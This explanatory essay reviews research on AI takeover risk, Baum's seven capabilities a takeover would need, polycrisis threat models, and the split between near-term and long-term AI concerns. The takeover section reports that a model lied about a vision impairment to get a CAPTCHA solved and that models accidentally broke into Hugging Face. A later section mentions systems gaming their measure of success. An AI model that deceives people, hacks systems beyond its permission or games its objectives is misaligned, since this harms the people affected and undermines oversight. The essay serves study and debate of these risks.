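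Baum took six capabilities from a list by Bostrom and added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic. He warned that the seven may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. In his simplified model, the risk is the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that AI could take over, which depends on the six capabilities. The second is the probability that an AI able to take over would do so with catastrophic results, which depends on its goals.

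| Characteristic | What the AI could do | Baum's view of the models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increase its own cognitive abilities | Far short: self-improvement worked only in narrow areas |
| Strategizing | Plan for distant goals against intelligent opponents | Far short: models struggled with simple planning |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Some promise, but models often made things up |
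| Hacking | Exploit security flaws for its own ends | Far short: models were tools for human hackers |
| Technology research | Invent technologies that give it power over people | Far short: models assisted human scientists |
| Economic productivity | Earn resources or make human workers unnecessary | Some promise, but the business case was uncertain |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue aims that lead to a takeover catastrophe | Unresolved |

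Strategizing mattered most to Baum's verdict because he found it hard to imagine a takeover without it. In one of his examples, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 failed, offering "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The evidence on manipulation was more worrying. In one widely cited incident, a model claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots.

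Baum couldn't determine whether a language model would have goals that lead it to take over. A language model's task is to pick the best next piece of text, and a model that understood the world might seize computers, or the whole planet, to do this better. A model without that understanding would have no such plan and probably couldn't take over. Baum's home page now says that the models "fell short across all seven", but the paper left the seventh, goals, unsettled.

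Baum thought there was a low, "perhaps very low", probability that the models of 2024 could take over. He would not put it at zero, because the models might have undiscovered abilities or might be hiding them, and nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires. He was less sure about future models. He expected the risk to stay low, mainly because deep learning, the method behind language models, seemed to have fundamental limits, but he noted that experts disagreed about this and that new models had repeatedly surprised people.

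Baum advised watching for changes in the seven characteristics and being ready to act, perhaps by halting development, if they came closer to what a takeover would require. He thought the evidence did not justify extreme measures such as AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a global moratorium enforced, if necessary, by airstrikes on data centres. Such strikes could start a war between nuclear powers, so the proposal involves another risk-risk tradeoff.

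Some of the ratings are now out of date. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete has risen steeply since March 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) called an accidental hack.

A model needs some ability to plan to finish a long software project, and models that break into another company's computers by accident are more than tools for human hackers. Neither development shows that AI could take over the world. Most software tasks have no intelligent opponent, and one successful break-in is far short of holding power against governments trying to take it back. But these are changes in strategizing and hacking, two of the characteristics Baum said to monitor, and by his reasoning they strengthen the case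 for stricter governance. He set no threshold for moving from monitoring to a halt, so it is unclear how much stricter governance should be.

### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

AI might also cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms that make one another worse. Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, explores this possibility in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. The paper begins with a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions. AI still causes cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality in this world.

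These harms interact because some weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can set off political conflict and leave governments less able to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Rich people may be so well protected from the damage that they have little reason to use their influence to stop it. Repeated crises also use up institutions' spare capacity. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else.

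Bales describes three ways this could end in permanent disaster. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Humans could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back. An AI takeover that would have failed against a healthy society could succeed against a weakened one. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately sets aside benefits such as better cyberdefence, so the argument is of little help in estimating a probability.

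If harms from AI build up gradually, resilience may have a larger role than Baum's argument about superintelligence allows. Until the final stages, society would be damaged but still working, so hospitals with spare beds, secure infrastructure and trusted sources of news could keep one harm from leading to the next. Baum's paper on language models includes a similar gradual route, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems until they can't manage without them. His doubt about resilience applies to the end of that process, when the AI systems already hold the power, and much less to the years before it. Resilience would not help in every case, though, because a dictatorship that had used AI to entrench itself could also be very resilient.

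Interacting harms also complicate integrated assessment. The basic form of Barrett's model treats types of catastrophe as independent. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…, which leaves out any tendency for one to cause another. Barrett suggests adding branches to the fault tree for combinations of events, but concedes that including many of them could be difficult.

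### Baum's view of AI among the other threats

GCRI does not appear to have completed a quantified assessment of all the risks. Baum and Barrett described their paper as a concept and "some initial work towards" such an assessment. Barrett's worked example covered only asteroids, extinct comets and nuclear war, with two ways of reducing the risk, and he called it highly idealized. Baum's home page lists separate models of nuclear war and AI takeover, but no study that quantifies all the risks together.

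Asteroids show why such a study is hard to finish. They are perhaps the best understood of the risks, since the physics is simple and astronomers can count them. Baum and Barrett cite a detailed 2016 analysis that put the threshold for a cataclysm at 200 megatons and found that asteroids only 300 metres across could release that much energy. Yet nobody knows what a 200-megaton impact would do to civilization over the long term. Analysts have little hope of estimating the long-term effects of ASI precisely when they can't do so for an asteroid.

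Without those numbers, Baum has no firm basis for ranking AI against the other threats, and his recent work doesn't rank them. In his July 2026 note, he names climate change, nuclear war and runaway AI together as examples of extreme catastrophe. He considers an imminent takeover by language models unlikely but sees "some worrying uncertainty". In an April 2025 commentary, he gave one reason for his scepticism, the "bags of heuristics" theory, which holds that language models rely on a large collection of rules of thumb rather than a general understanding of the world.

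Baum and Barrett argue that there may be few good opportunities to reduce a large risk, so Baum couldn't decide where to work from even a reliable ranking of risks by size. His choice of projects is better evidence of his priorities. For 2025 and 2026, his home page lists three commentaries on AI risk and seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk. He now thinks that experts who take their analysis straight to officials, as he did for most of his career, exclude ordinary citizens from policy and leave nobody to push back when governments go wrong. He recommends helping citizens to organize, and cites public opposition to data centres as a case in which they are already changing AI policy.

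## Reconciling near-term and long-term concerns about AI

Even people who work only on AI disagree about which of its dangers deserve attention. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) describes a split between two factions. Presentists want people to concentrate on the AI that exists today or will exist soon. Futurists want them to concentrate on much more advanced AI, such as ASI, that may come later and could transform the world. Baum takes neither side and admits that this division is a generalization, since some experts think both deserve attention. He wants the factions to spend less energy on their dispute and more on work that both think worthwhile.

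His main example of the dispute is a 2016 article in *The New York Times* by Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft. Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others had been warning that machines might become smarter than humans and threaten humanity. Crawford called this worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as software that exposes African-Americans to harsher prison sentences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had already compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

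### Motives and a proposed realignment

Baum identifies two different motives among futurists. Some want to build a machine with general intelligence because they see it as the great goal of their field, even if the work has no practical use for years. Others begin with an ethical concern for future generations and conclude that AI matters if it has any chance of changing the course of civilization. They weigh AI against nuclear war and global warming as priorities and give little thought to biased software. Baum finds it ironic that believing all lives count equally leads some people to fight racial bias and others to set it aside because its effects may not last.

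Presentists tend to be practical. Many AI researchers prefer systems they can build and test, and they fear that talk of superhuman machines will damage their reputations. They have some reason to fear this, because early researchers predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon, and when it didn't, the field went through an "AI winter" of low interest. Presentists who care about social problems also find that politicians and the public would rather discuss current ones.

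Each faction therefore includes people who care mainly about society and people who care mainly about the technology. Baum proposes that they regroup into "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its intellectual merit. He sides with the societalists because he thinks everyone has a responsibility to help society.

Baum rewrites Crawford's passage to show what would change. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a scientific achievement, and Musk and Bostrom are no longer the opponents. He keeps Crawford's concern about inequality, adds the safety of medical products and self-driving cars and the ethics of military AI, and ends with "some chance" of an existential threat.

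But Baum's division between societalists and intellectualists leaves out an important group, the many people who develop AI to make money. A company could also present itself as societalist by arguing that society benefits from getting powerful AI quickly. Presentists and futurists who wanted to slow that company down would gain little from defeating the intellectualists.

### Three activities for both factions

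In a short article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) suggested three things that both factions could support, and the later paper develops them.

Baum would start by changing the social norms of AI research, so that researchers normally expect to work for society's benefit. This assumes that researchers who try to help usually succeed, and that the norm will last until what is now long-term AI becomes near-term, when the same researchers would apply it to more powerful systems. He cites the durability of norms against slavery and racism. But laws and most of the public support those norms, and a professional norm among AI researchers might not survive strong commercial pressure. He also suggests that futurists would benefit because researchers who reflect on ethics may come to care about future generations. A presentist might see that as losing allies. The factions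 would also disagree about what to teach, since a university with room for only one ethics course would have to divide it between loss of control of AI and discrimination.

The next activity is technical research that would make any AI safer. Baum's example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It covers five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping a system from gaming its measure of success
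- supervising systems when human feedback is scarce or difficult
- letting systems explore safely
- keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions

Baum illustrates side effects with a drone that should kill terrorists but not civilians, and a superintelligence that should trade stocks without attacking anyone. In both cases, a machine pursues one goal and does damage its designers didn't want.

This works only if methods developed on today's systems still work on much more capable ones. In his account of the futurists, Baum cites Ben Goertzel's hypothesis that general intelligence differs qualitatively from narrow intelligence, which gives a reason for doubt. The doubt is weaker now that language models handle many kinds of task, since research on current systems is no longer confined to narrow AI.

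It is less clear whether the research is equally useful to both factions. Baum reports that people on both sides praised the 2016 paper. But in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) place that paper firmly in the history of AI safety, the field more concerned with catastrophic risk. They write that researchers in AI ethics ask whose values a system's objective represents. A sentencing tool could pursue its objective without side effects and still be unjust. A laboratory with one post to fill might have to choose between someone who tests hiring software for discrimination and someone who studies how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors.

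Policy is the last of the three. In 2016 Baum blamed governments' limited capacity on weak links with AI researchers, libertarian attitudes in the technology industry and private salaries that the public sector can't match. He recommends fellowships and permanent government jobs for AI experts, and expects work on current problems to teach officials and legal scholars things they will need later. This assumes that the expertise and institutions will remain useful as the technology changes. To help policy last, Baum cites a proposal to write it in general terms, such as a requirement to choose the design "more beneficial to society". Such a rule would last, but only because it leaves the disputed question to whoever enforces it. An agency with twenty inspectors would still have to decide how many should check welfare software and how many should test the most advanced models for dangerous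 abilities.

Baum says that such opportunities "require no compromise or other sacrifice", but he overlooks what else the money could buy. Suppose each faction has 5 units to spend. A unit spent on its own project gives it 1 unit of benefit and the other faction nothing, while a unit spent on a shared project gives each faction 0.6. If both fund the shared project, each gets 6 units of benefit, against 5 if both fund their own. But if only one funds the shared project, it gets 3 and the other gets 8. Each does best when it funds its own project and the other funds the shared one, so they need a way to hold each other to an agreement. If a unit spent on the shared project gave each faction less than 0.5, both would do better funding their own projects.

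### Mainstreaming and co-benefits

The proposal is partly a strategy for futurists, who find it harder to win support for their concerns. Baum and Barrett say that researchers can sometimes present an analysis of catastrophic risk directly to decision-makers. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, reported that research on nuclear winter influenced his efforts to reduce the nuclear threat. This often fails because decision-makers don't share the researchers' ethics or don't want to hear the findings.

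One alternative is mainstreaming, or attaching a neglected risk to an issue that people already care about. Natural hazards specialists developed it for communities that were vulnerable to disasters but more interested in economic development. Baum and Barrett suggest raising the risk from ASI in discussions of unemployment, since an ASI might be able to do nearly any job.

Another approach is to promote an action for its co-benefits, meaning its benefits other than reducing the risk. A city can encourage cycling for people's health and reduce emissions without mentioning climate change. Baum's advice on norms is similar. He recommends approaching AI researchers about discrimination or the safety of self-driving cars, partly because the habits they form may later help with more advanced AI.

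There is now some evidence that popular issues attract more support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States. They showed each person four messages at a time and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers work mainly for advocacy groups and want to build public demand for AI regulation, but the ranking is still fairly informative because people had to choose between messages.

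The test measured which messages appeal to people, but mainstreaming also depends on whether the policies those people support would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who signs a petition about jobs may want retraining or unemployment pay, and neither would make a takeover less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect the problem to political action, because they see retraining as their own responsibility. Mainstreaming is more promising when one policy, such as a requirement for outside testing before a company releases a model, deals with both problems.

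### The medium term

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum looks for common ground in the medium term, the period between near-term and long-term AI. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. His medium-term AI hypothesis is that some part of the medium term matters from both presentist and futurist perspectives.

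Presentists might care about the medium term because their present concerns will continue into it. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons because the weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians has reason to ask what happens when they can. Futurists might care because people will design the first human-level AI during the medium term. But Baum describes a possible "dead zone", a stretch of time too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. A dead zone is more likely if the medium term is long. If human-level AI were 500 years away, he says, presentists would be unlikely to take an interest.

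Baum checks the hypothesis in four areas and finds mixed support. Support is strongest for governance institutions, which can last for decades. The United Nations Security Council, for example, still has the permanent members chosen after the Second World War. Support is weaker for cooperation between AI projects, because treaties are hard to agree and voluntary efforts were still young. Militaries already had some interest in general AI, but he couldn't tell how important they would be in developing it.

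For companies, the answer depended on whether research towards general AI would make money along the way, because the profits would make AI harder to govern. The research now seems to make money, since Roytburg and Miller describe large technology firms putting growing resources into language models and advancing towards general AI with few checks. Corporate incentives are therefore a better example of a shared concern than they were in 2020. However, Baum did not ask presentists or futurists for their views, so the hypothesis remains a claim about what they ought to find important.

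### Better distinctions and narrower agreements

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that presentists and futurists have reasons to use each other's work. Futurists should take an interest in the policies and collaborations being developed now because these could affect long-term outcomes. Presentists could benefit from futurists' forecasting and contingency planning. These selfish reasons to cooperate are useful if neither side is likely to adopt the other's ethics.

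In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. Researchers can combine these in many ways, for example by studying how today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations.

That example challenges Baum's suggestion that present cases of racial bias may have little long-term effect compared with transformative AI. If they did have lasting effects, futurists would have a direct reason to work on them, and the factions would have less to reconcile. Clearer terms won't remove every disagreement, though, because, as Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge, people also differ over whether to put the worst-off first, what they owe to future generations and how fast AI will advance.

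*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Stix and Maas think the approach suits AI policy because the underlying disputes are hard to resolve and some decisions are urgent. For example, a presentist might support limits on AI-generated disinformation to protect the next election, while a futurist might support them because a society that can't agree on facts would handle advanced AI badly.

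Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It could also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits them to nothing. They would do better to agree on a certification scheme with named tests. That is more demanding than Baum's call for policy in general terms, and it would expose disputes over priorities, because the two sides would have to choose the tests together.

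### Whether the two concerns compete

Crawford's complaint persisted after 2016. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Like Crawford, they assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that assumption on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom). Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

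Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than existential ones. The strongest sign of a drop was in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance). In the larger third experiment, the effect was a non-significant rise of 0.11.

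This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones.

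The caution is right, because a person can rate two dangers highly, but a funder can't spend the same money on both. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure grants, legislators' time, newspaper space or researchers' careers, nor did they follow people through months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly describes the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

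There is clearer evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately than that they compete. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one field. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields, so many of these links could be lost if a few people left.

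The separation may be less complete than that suggests. Roytburg and Miller classified work by its keywords, and 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Safety and ethics also don't match futurism and presentism exactly, since a safety researcher may work on the reliability of current systems. Two fields can also work apart without taking money from each other. Showing competition would require evidence that funding or official attention for one fell because it rose for the other.

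There is little sign that the factions have reconciled as Baum hoped. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) find a persistent divide between AI safety and AI ethics that affects which risks governments and companies put first. They propose "critical bridging", in which the two fields work together on shared problems. Baum made a similar proposal in 2016.
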